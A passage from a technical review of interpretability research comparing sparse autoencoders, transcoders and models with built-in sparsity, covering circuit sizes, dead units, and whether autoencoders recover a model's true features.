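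The circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they also leave attention unexplained. Korznikov and colleagues did not look for circuits in their dense models, so their results show that the ST has small circuits for easy predictions, but not how much smaller TopK makes them.

### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues compared weight-sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many of the model's units as they could while keeping the task loss low, replacing each removed unit's activation with its average value. The remaining units form a circuit, whose size they measured by counting its edges, the non-zero weights that connect those units. At the same task loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with similar overall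 loss.

The circuit for closing strings, which relies on the neuron that distinguishes double quotation marks from single ones, has only 9 edges. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A high enough average indicates a list inside another list.

Gao and colleagues also used the bracket circuit to predict a failure. If the model uses an average, a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to miss a bracket. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence of understanding than a high AutoInterp score.

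Understanding each such circuit took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose the three they studied closely because those looked simple. Only some units in these circuits had the same meaning across all the training data, and for harder tasks concepts were often spread over several units. The 16-fold reduction is mainly evidence for sparse weights rather than TopK, since these models keep a quarter of their activations. Their circuit sizes can't be compared with those of the ST because one study counts edges and the other counts neurons.

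### Ordinary neurons are better than their reputation

The case for built-in sparsity assumes that the neurons of ordinary models are hard to interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by running a standard set of autoencoder tests, SAEBench, on the MLP neurons themselves. They also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons at each token. This step happens only during the analysis, so the model's own computation and predictions stay the same. The AutoInterp scores below come from a middle layer of each model:

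| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| All MLP neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Ten most active MLP neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| MLP neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Keeping only the ten most active neurons brings the score to within 0.01 of the autoencoder's. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that dense neurons are polysemantic mostly in their weaker activations. It also suggests a simpler explanation for part of built-in sparsity's success, which is that it removes weak activations that were always hard to interpret.

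But those weak activations matter in a dense model. The ten most active neurons account for only 16% of the variance of the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, compared with 70% and 59% for the autoencoders. Clear descriptions of those neurons therefore cover only a small part of what the layer does. In the ST, the eight active neurons produce the layer's whole output, so ignoring the rest loses nothing. This is a better argument for built-in sparsity than the AutoInterp scores alone.

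The row for random weights shows that neurons that have learned nothing still score 0.679 in Gemma, perhaps because they respond to particular tokens, which are easy to describe. Gemma's trained neurons beat that baseline by less than a third as much as the autoencoder does, so "nearly as interpretable" is generous unless one keeps only the strongest activations. Scores from different studies are not comparable either. The narrow dense story model scored 0.565 in the ST experiment, well below the random neurons here, but this gap probably reflects differences between the tests more than between the models.

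A small human test gave less favourable results for all four kinds of unit. One of the researchers read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 units of each kind from Gemma, without knowing where each unit came from. They found a clear pattern in 14 of the ordinary neurons, 18 of the neurons from the ten-neuron version, 15 of the autoencoder latents and 27 of the transcoder latents. One person's judgement of 50 units of each kind is too little evidence to distinguish 14 from 18, but it suggests that most autoencoder latents are also hard for a person to interpret.

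Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a similar conclusion about circuits. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 sentence pairs to rank the units by their effect on the choice between singular and plural. They then set all but the top units to their average activations and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

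About 200 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as many units as were needed with autoencoder latents. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because many of these used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where no activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Circuits made of these coordinates needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made of neurons. The older method of ranking units was also noisy. Arora and colleagues used one that treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed for each input, which makes a unit's contribution easier to calculate.

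They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for this question had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Single neurons in a dense model can therefore also have clear and powerful effects, so the steering results for the TopK LM alone don't show that sparsity was necessary.

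The dense model's main disadvantage is the number of neurons left to explain. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many for a person to interpret easily. The ST's median of 12 is far lower, but it comes from a tiny model predicting obvious words in children's stories. Nobody has yet compared neuron circuits in a TopK model and a dense one on the same task at the same loss.

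### Do interpretable units help with a practical task?

Interpretable units should eventually help people do something better than they could without them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for autoencoders by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with new kinds of jailbreak (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). A detector that uses a few interpretable latents might be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so might work better on new jailbreaks.

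The detectors that used autoencoder latents did worse than linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's ordinary activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, and takes little compute to train. Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to basic research on autoencoders, partly because of this result.

The problem extends beyond harmful prompts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without an autoencoder achieved similar results in several other uses that had looked promising, including finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of this work, also warns that lower reconstruction error may not make an autoencoder more useful for such tasks.

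The experiments on the ST, the TopK LM, MoE-X and the weight-sparse models measure descriptions, selectivity, steering and circuits, but none compares a detector that uses a few built-in sparse units with a linear probe. The closest evidence is from ordinary neurons. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a few units to recognise properties of a text, such as its sentiment. In Gemma, accuracy was 0.846 with autoencoder latents, 0.827 with all MLP neurons, and 0.768 with the ten most active neurons, which was below the 0.798 for neurons with random weights. Keeping only the most active neurons made them easier to describe, but it also removed information that the classifiers needed.

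Built-in sparsity might avoid this problem, because the model learns to put the information it needs into the few active units. It could also fail in the same way as autoencoders, if the information that matters for a task is spread over many units with no simple description. The ST can't be used to test this on harmful prompts, because it was trained only on children's stories. The TopK LM was trained on web text and would be a better candidate. The right comparison would be with a linear probe on a dense model that predicts text equally well.

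## Why do some units never fire?

Some units in a sparse layer stay inactive whatever text the model reads. These dead units occur in both autoencoders and transformers with built-in sparsity, for much the same reason. TopK passes gradient back only to the units it keeps, so a unit that is never in the top k gets none of the updates that would help it get there.

### How a unit dies

Suppose an autoencoder with three latents, k = 1 and no b_pre sees the input (2, 1) at the first training step and (1, 2) at the second. The gradient for the active latent's encoder row is always a multiple of the input, so if the reconstruction is too small, training adds some of the input to that row. Suppose it adds a tenth of the input each time.

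| Latent | Encoder row at the start | Value on (2, 1) at the start | Value on (1, 2) at the start | Value on (1, 2) after step 1 | Value on (1, 2) after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Second | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At the start, the third latent would have won on (1, 2), by 0.9 to 0.8. But (2, 1) comes first, and the first latent wins on it. Its encoder row changes from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3), which raises its value on (1, 2) to 1.2, so it wins the second step too and its row moves towards (1, 2). The third latent's row hasn't changed, but its value is now far below the first latent's on both inputs.

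In real training, a latent is less likely to stay dead. A batch contains thousands of inputs, and a latent gets some gradient if it is in the top k for any of them. A latent that isn't selected can also recover by chance if the selected latents later change to fit other inputs. Inside a transformer, the inputs to a layer keep changing as the earlier layers learn, which gives a dead neuron more chances to recover. But the usual training method for transformers also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including the weights of neurons that receive no gradient, which tends to make a dead neuron even less likely to be selected.

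Units can also die with ReLU and an L1 penalty instead of TopK. The penalty pushes every active unit's value down. If a unit's value before ReLU becomes negative on all inputs, its output is always zero and it gets no gradient, even though no other unit has taken its place.

### Reviving latents in an autoencoder

The most direct remedy is resampling, which means periodically checking for dead latents and giving them new weights. For GPT-2 small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compares TopK autoencoders with ReLU autoencoders whose dead latents were resampled four times during training. The resampled autoencoders had few dead latents, generally no more than the TopK ones.

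The OpenAI team changed the starting weights of its TopK autoencoders. Each latent begins with a random decoder direction and an encoder row parallel to it, though training can then change the two separately. From the start, a latent responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. If the two directions were unrelated, a latent that was among the top k would usually add something irrelevant, and training would probably reduce its value.

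The team also added an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents a task of their own. The autoencoder first makes its normal reconstruction x̂, leaving an error e = x − x̂. It then selects the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, and uses their decoder directions to build a reconstruction ê of that error. The full training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) · ‖e − ê‖².

In the small autoencoder from the second section, the error was (0.06, −0.06, 0.18), with a squared length of 0.0396. The fifth latent had a value of 0.1 and was not among the top two. Suppose it is dead and has the decoder direction (0, 0, 1). With only this latent in the auxiliary step, ê = (0, 0, 0.1), and the remaining error is (0.06, −0.06, 0.08), with a squared length of 0.0136. The gradient raises the latent's value towards 0.18 and turns its direction towards the rest of the error. The latent learns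 to represent something that the live latents miss, without first needing a value in the top two. The auxiliary step adds only about 10% to the computation, because the encoder has already calculated the values of all the latents.

Without remedies, up to 90% of the latents died in a GPT-2 small autoencoder with 2 million latents. With both the matched starting weights and the auxiliary loss, 7% were dead in a GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million latents, which is still more than a million. The two autoencoders differ in language model and dictionary size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the remedies. But larger dictionaries normally have a larger share of dead latents, which makes the 7% more impressive. In an Anthropic autoencoder from the same year, about 65% of the 34 million latents were dead.

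The auxiliary loss has a side effect on rare concepts. The team counts a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. A latent for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead even if it worked perfectly, and the auxiliary loss would then push it towards some other use.

### A million latents on Gemma 3 4B

These remedies matter, but so do less visible details of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who found that many transcoder latents closely match single neurons, trained transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B with two separate codebases. One was built for TopK and the other for JumpReLU, though they also ran TopK in the second. The table gives the number of latents that were active at least once in a sample of about 200,000 tokens:

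| Codebase and activation | 262,144 latents | 524,288 latents | About 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK codebase, TopK with k = 64 | 259,000 | – | 895,000 |
| JumpReLU codebase, JumpReLU | 202,000 | 263,000 | 262,000 |
| JumpReLU codebase, TopK with k = 64 | 83,000 | 100,000 | 111,000 |

With JumpReLU, going from half a million latents to a million added no live ones, even though the codebase included a small penalty meant to prevent dead latents. All the latents in the larger JumpReLU transcoder that matched a neuron survived. Of those that didn't match one, 66% had a decoder vector shorter than 0.1, so they could add almost nothing to the output even if they became active.

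TopK had the fewest live latents of all when it ran in the JumpReLU codebase (last row), so the choice between TopK and JumpReLU can't by itself explain why latents die. Shabalin and Piotrowski blame the combination of the starting weights and the sparsity penalty. In the TopK codebase, every encoder row starts with a length of about 0.58. In the JumpReLU codebase, the starting length is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so it halves each time the dictionary quadruples in size.

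This is probably only part of the explanation. A JumpReLU run that started with the longer encoder rows still had some dead latents, and TopK doesn't normally need a sparsity penalty. The codebases also differ in other ways that could matter. For example, the TopK codebase starts with k = 256 and lowers it gradually, which gives many more latents a gradient early in training, when a few latents can most easily take over. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test these differences separately.

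The final value of k also affects how many latents stay alive. In the TopK codebase, the million-latent transcoder had 754,000 live latents with k = 32 and 939,000 with k = 128. Starting the encoder rows at the directions of the model's own neurons, plus a little noise, left even fewer dead latents, mainly in the sparser transcoders.

Public transcoders vary just as widely. In the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders tested, 63% to 81% of the latents were active at least once in a sample of web text, compared with 85% to 99% in a collection for the Qwen 3 models. Two TopK transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B reached 97% and 99%, but they were smaller, with at most 131,072 latents.

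A latent that fires may still have learned very little. In the TopK transcoders with 262,144 latents, those that didn't match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their own random starting directions. Unrelated directions in a space this large have a similarity near zero, so many of these latents had kept much of their random initialization. A low share of dead latents is therefore, by itself, a weak sign of quality.

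### Keeping neurons alive inside a transformer

Models with built-in sparsity can use some of the same remedies. Every 1,000 training steps, Korznikov and colleagues give new random weights to any neuron in the Sparse Transformer (ST) that is active on fewer than five in a million tokens. The average neuron in their main model is active on one token in 1,024, almost 200 times that threshold, so the rule affects only neurons that almost never fire or don't fire at all.

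This works well up to a certain width:

| Neurons per layer | k | Dead neurons | Live neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 3.5% | About 7,900 |
| 16,384 | 16 | 15.7% | About 13,800 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 22.9% | About 12,600 |

Doubling the width at k = 8 gives only about 60% more live neurons. Greater sparsity isn't the only cause of dead neurons, because with 16,384 neurons and k = 16, the average neuron is active exactly as often as in the main model, yet the share of dead neurons is more than four times as high. Perhaps children's stories don't contain enough distinct patterns to occupy so many neurons in a model this small. Late resets may also achieve little, because the learning rate falls to a thirtieth of its starting value by the end of training, leaving a neuron with new random weights little chance to learn.

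The TopK LM's annealing should also help, because it delays the strict competition between units.

In weight-sparse transformers, a neuron can die when its weights are so small that training sets them all to zero. If it has neither incoming nor outgoing weights, the gradient can't easily restore them, because the gradient for each set depends on the other set being non-zero. Gao and colleagues therefore keep at least four non-zero weights for every neuron and attention channel.

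Gao and colleagues aren't sure this rule is worth keeping. It makes the loss worse, and its effect on interpretability is unclear. It may also keep useless neurons alive, which would make a random sample of neurons look more polysemantic than the ones that matter. Even with the rule, the models have many dead neurons, and Gao and colleagues hope better ways of resetting them would make training more efficient.

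Units also stop firing in models trained with an L1 penalty. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models of up to 2 billion parameters with ReLU and an L1 penalty on the MLP activations, mainly to make them faster. At the penalty they recommend, more than 30% of the neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model became permanently inactive, and stronger penalties deactivated considerably more.

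Most of these neurons died very early in training, so Cetin and colleagues tried training without the penalty for 5,000 steps and then raising it over the next 5,000. As an alternative, they found the neurons whose values before ReLU were always negative and, after every training step, replaced their incoming gate weights w with

0.9w + 0.1 × random noise.

The noise has the same spread as the model's starting weights, so the weights of a neuron that stays dead gradually become like newly initialized ones. Both methods removed almost all the dead neurons.

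### What counts as dead?

These percentages are hard to compare because each study uses its own definition:

| Units | Definition of dead | Share dead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 autoencoder, 16 million latents | Silent for 10 million tokens | 7% |
| ST, 8,192 neurons per layer | Active on fewer than one in a million validation tokens | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B transcoder, TopK codebase, 1 million latents | Silent in a sample of about 200,000 tokens | About 15% |
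| Gemma 3 4B transcoder, JumpReLU, 1 million latents | Silent in a sample of about 200,000 tokens | About 75% |
| The same JumpReLU transcoder, only latents that don't match a neuron | Decoder direction shorter than 0.1 | 66% |
| L1-trained model, 1.5 billion parameters | Permanently inactive | Over 30% |

A unit that is active on one token in a million would be active about ten times in 10 million tokens, so it would almost certainly count as alive in the GPT-4 autoencoder. In the ST it would be right on the boundary between alive and dead. If its activations are spread evenly through the text, the chance of seeing it active at least once in a sample of 200,000 tokens is 1 − e^−0.2, or about 18%.

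The 15% for the Gemma transcoder could therefore include many latents that fire rarely, so it doesn't show that the transcoder has more dead latents than the GPT-4 autoencoder. The transcoder's average latent is active only about 12 times in 200,000 tokens, so a much rarer one could easily be missing from the sample. The gap between the two Gemma codebases is more reliable because both counts use the same definition and sample size.

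### What a dead unit costs

A dead latent doesn't change the frozen model, but it can make the autoencoder's description of the model less complete. Whatever the latent could have represented stays in the reconstruction error or gets mixed into other latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports substantially worse reconstruction and wasted training computation when many latents die.

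A dead neuron wastes the model's own capacity but leaves no such gap, because a neuron that is never active contributes nothing that needs explaining. In the ST with 16,384 neurons per layer and k = 8, the dead neurons hold about 9.6 million weights. Excluding the vocabulary matrices, that is more than twice as many weights as in the whole dense model that predicts as well as the main ST. Developers could delete these neurons after training with almost no effect on the predictions, but they would already have used compute to train them.

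It is less clear that a model would predict better if its dead neurons came back to life. Cetin and colleagues tested this on their 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Loss (nats) | Average accuracy on seven tests | Active neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No L1 penalty | 2.255 | 46.4% | 911 |
| Recommended penalty | 2.297 | 46.2% | 29 |
| Recommended penalty, with resets | 2.298 | 46.6% | 29 |
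| Much stronger penalty, raised gradually | 2.293 | 45.9% | 108 |

The resets revived nearly a third of the neurons, but the loss stayed the same, and the small gain in accuracy could be chance. At this setting, the model apparently had enough neurons without the revived ones. A gradual increase in the penalty lowered the loss slightly but left almost four times as many neurons active, which defeats part of the purpose. Spare neurons might be more useful in a sparser model or after longer training.

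Resetting a neuron in a transformer can also erase something the model has learned, whereas resetting a latent in an autoencoder changes only the description of the model. Under the ST's rule, a neuron that correctly handles a word found once in 300,000 tokens would get new random weights at the next check. Little is lost if the model is trained on simple children's stories, but a model of ordinary text has to learn many names and facts that are even rarer.

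## Do autoencoders recover the units a model computes with?

An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well using units that the model doesn't use. This is hard to check in a dense model because nobody has a list of the model's true features. For the same reason, if the autoencoder has no latent for a feature, researchers can't tell whether it missed the feature or the model doesn't use it. In a model with built-in sparsity, the sparse units are known in advance, so researchers can fit an autoencoder to the model and count how many of those units the autoencoder finds.

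### A test with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on the middle MLP layer of the Sparse Transformer (ST). At each token, at most eight of the layer's 8,192 neurons are active, and the layer's output is the sum of one vector from each active neuron. They fitted a TopK autoencoder to this output, and a transcoder that predicts the same output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents and k = 8, matching the layer, so each had enough latents to represent every neuron's vector.

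To measure recovery, they took each true vector and found the learned direction closest to it. The mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average of these best matches:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ),

where the uᵢ are the N true vectors and the rⱼ are the learned directions. Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learned directions are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The best matches have cosines of 1 and 0.6, so the MMCS is 0.8.

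The autoencoder's decoder directions scored a cosine of 0.465 (about 62 degrees), and the transcoder's output directions scored 0.709 (about 45 degrees). Random directions would score roughly 0.24, because each true vector is scored against the closest of 8,192 directions. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, and the largest of 8,192 such values is about 3.8 times that. The chance level could be higher if the ST's vectors are concentrated in some parts of the space. The autoencoder's score is about 30% of the way from chance to perfect recovery, and the transcoder's is about 62%.

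The autoencoder's reconstruction looked much better than its recovery. Its normalised error was only 0.038, compared with 0.010 for the transcoder. The ranking also held for other values of k and other ways of choosing the active latents. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Method of selection | Error, autoencoder | Error, transcoder | MMCS, autoencoder | MMCS, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
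| TopK, k = 4 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

Methods with the same reconstruction error can differ considerably in how well they recover the neurons. The Matryoshka transcoder and the ordinary TopK autoencoder both have an error of 0.036, but the transcoder's recovery score is 0.559 and the autoencoder's is 0.464.

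### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

This result counts against reconstruction as a training objective because the conditions were ideal for it. Fitting an autoencoder assumes that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. This is true by construction for the ST's MLP output, but only a hypothesis for a dense model. The autoencoder also had the right number of latents and the right k, which nobody knows for a dense model. It still learned different directions, which reconstruct the output almost as well as the ST's own.

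Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to its stricter task of reproducing what the layer does to every input. But the transcoder also gets more useful information. The layer's input determines the eight active neurons through one matrix multiplication, ReLU and a TopK step, which a transcoder can copy. The autoencoder receives only the sum of the neurons' outputs, and its encoder has to identify in a single linear step which of 8,192 overlapping directions contributed to that sum. Even with a perfect decoder, it might activate the wrong latents, so training may favour directions that are easier to tell apart. The test shows that standard autoencoders recover these neurons poorly, but it doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the input.

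*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that an objective based only on reconstruction can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. If two neurons were always active together in the same proportion, one latent for their sum would reconstruct both and leave room for another latent.

The test covers one layer of one five-layer model trained on children's stories. The average seems to include dead neurons, whose vectors never appear in the output. Only 3.5% of the model's neurons are dead, so leaving them out would probably raise the scores by less than 0.02. More fundamentally, the test treats the ST's neurons as the correct units. An autoencoder latent that combines two related neurons would lower the MMCS even if a person found that latent sensible.

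### Common features and rare ones

Artificial data can show which features an autoencoder misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct average L0.

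When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. These three methods let the number of active latents vary between inputs. Korznikov and colleagues think this leaves training more room to find alternative solutions.

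Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. In a test where the frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Missing a feature that occurs once in 300,000 inputs adds almost nothing to an autoencoder's average error.

Something similar may have happened in the ST. Among the 20 neurons that Korznikov and colleagues examined by hand, one for introducing a surprise in a story was active 11,405 times in their sample, while one for the phrase "made sure" was active only 182 times. If the autoencoder found the common neurons and missed the rare ones, its average would not show the difference. Missing rare neurons would be a serious weakness for safety work, where the features of most interest, such as signs of deception, may be rare.

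### What happens when k is wrong

In a dense model, researchers have to guess how many features are active. They usually treat k as a compromise between a short description and an accurate one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that k has a correct value and that setting it lower gives incorrect latents.

One test used 50 artificial features, some of which tended to occur together. The features' directions were at right angles to each other, and an average of 11 features were active at a time. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

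The cause is again the reconstruction objective. If an autoencoder can use only five latents to describe 11 active features, its error is lower when each latent also includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88. Training would therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there, and researchers who compared the two autoencoders by error would choose the trained one over the correct one.

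Features that rarely occur together cause a similar problem, because a latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent with a negative Harry Potter component. Steering a model with such a latent would affect several unrelated concepts at once, which could be one reason steering with autoencoders often gives disappointing results.

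One way to look for a suitable L0 without knowing the true features is to measure how much the decoder directions overlap, using the mean absolute cosine similarity between pairs. In the artificial data, this overlap was smallest at the true L0. For autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used a few latents also worked best near that point. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. For one layer of Gemma, however, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the method is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the right one.

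This somewhat favors autoencoders, because a poorly chosen L0 may explain part of their poor record, and L0 is easy to change. JumpReLU autoencoders settled near the true L0 on their own over a wide range of sparsity penalties. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it during training also gave correct features, but starting too low did lasting damage.

The ST results fit this pattern, since halving k to 4 made recovery much worse and doubling it to 16 changed little. But even with the correct value, k = 8, the autoencoder recovered the neurons poorly. The artificial features were much easier to separate, with 50 directions at right angles in 100 dimensions, while the ST has 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions.

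### Latents with holes in them

An autoencoder can learn the wrong units if some features imply others, even when there are few features and the autoencoder has ample capacity. One example is the latent for female words that did not activate on "Lily". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this problem feature absorption and traced one case in detail.

In an autoencoder fitted to an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to stand for words that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word was active instead. The cosine similarity between this second latent's direction and the "starts with S" direction was about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the same information.

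To check that the model used this information, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" latent made the model much less likely to answer S, but had no significant effect once they took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction.

Training favours this arrangement because it is sparser. Let f₀ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₁ the direction for the rest of what "short" means, both of length 1 and at right angles. With one latent for each direction, the word needs two active latents, each with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. A single latent that points along f₀ + f₁ reconstructs the same vector with a value of √2, about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but the merged latent frees one of the k places.

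Four artificial features were enough to produce absorption. The autoencoder learned all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the first feature's latent absorbed the second's direction, and the second's latent stopped responding whenever both were present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and conclude that changing the dictionary size or L0 won't remove it. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption considerably, but they recovered fewer of the ST's neurons than ordinary TopK autoencoders did.

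### Two runs, two dictionaries

If autoencoders found a model's true features, two autoencoders fitted to the same activations should find the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of TopK autoencoders trained on the same text in the same order, with only the random starting weights changed.

Latents come in no particular order, so each latent in one autoencoder was paired with one in the other to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The shared fraction was 42% for autoencoders with 32,768 latents fitted to an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 latents fitted to Llama 3 8B.

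The latents found in only one of the two runs were less interpretable on average, but some were very clear, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Comparing more runs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries from different runs overlapped less as they added latents, and also when they used a larger k. The first result is evidence against one possible defence of autoencoders, that the model has a very long list of features and each run finds a different part of it. If that were true, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because each would contain more of the list.

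The instability depends partly on the training method. Longer training increased the overlap, which was also higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of small L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in both runs. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, adding an L1 penalty to TopK also made its most influential latents far more repeatable. But repeatable latents aren't necessarily correct, since two runs can share an error such as absorption, which also occurs with an L1 penalty.

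Paulo and Belrose don't recommend abandoning autoencoders. They regard the latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than the list of features the model uses. Such a decomposition is enough for generating hypotheses about a model, but it can't support a claim that the model lacks a feature.

### Is there one correct list?

Researchers also have to choose a dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any size gives a canonical list of features, meaning a unique and complete list whose features can't be divided further.

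Latents from larger autoencoders on GPT-2 small were moved into smaller ones to test whether the smaller ones were complete. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error adds information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while one that raises the error duplicates information it already covered. An autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close counterpart in one with 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, about twice the increase in the larger one's error.

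A larger dictionary captures some features that a smaller one misses, but it also tends to merge features that the smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can learn one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. An autoencoder with nine latents can learn one for each combination and describe the blue square with a single latent, which is sparser but leaves no latent for "blue" alone.

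Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by fitting a second autoencoder to the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder described each of 49,152 latents from GPT-2 with an average of four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

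The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they miss much of what many latents contain. The work also covers only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. This advice is reasonable if the task has a measurable result, but less helpful to someone who wants to know everything a model represents.

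### Comparing autoencoders with random ones

Supporters of autoencoders often cite their good results on several standard tests as evidence that they find real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested how much of this success depends on learned features. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an average L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B, but froze or constrained part of each one. Some had fixed random decoder directions. Others could change their decoder directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third group had fixed random encoder directions.

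The results below are for BatchTopK. The classification test uses a single latent to recognise a property of a text, such as its sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
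| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The autoencoder whose decoder was kept near its random starting values matched the fully trained one at editing, and its latents were almost as easy to describe. The autoencoder with a random decoder came close to the fully trained one in classification. With tens of thousands of latents, almost any property will match some of them by chance, so a good score from the best latent is weak evidence that the autoencoder learned a feature for that property.

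The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is too strong. It is based on comparing the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

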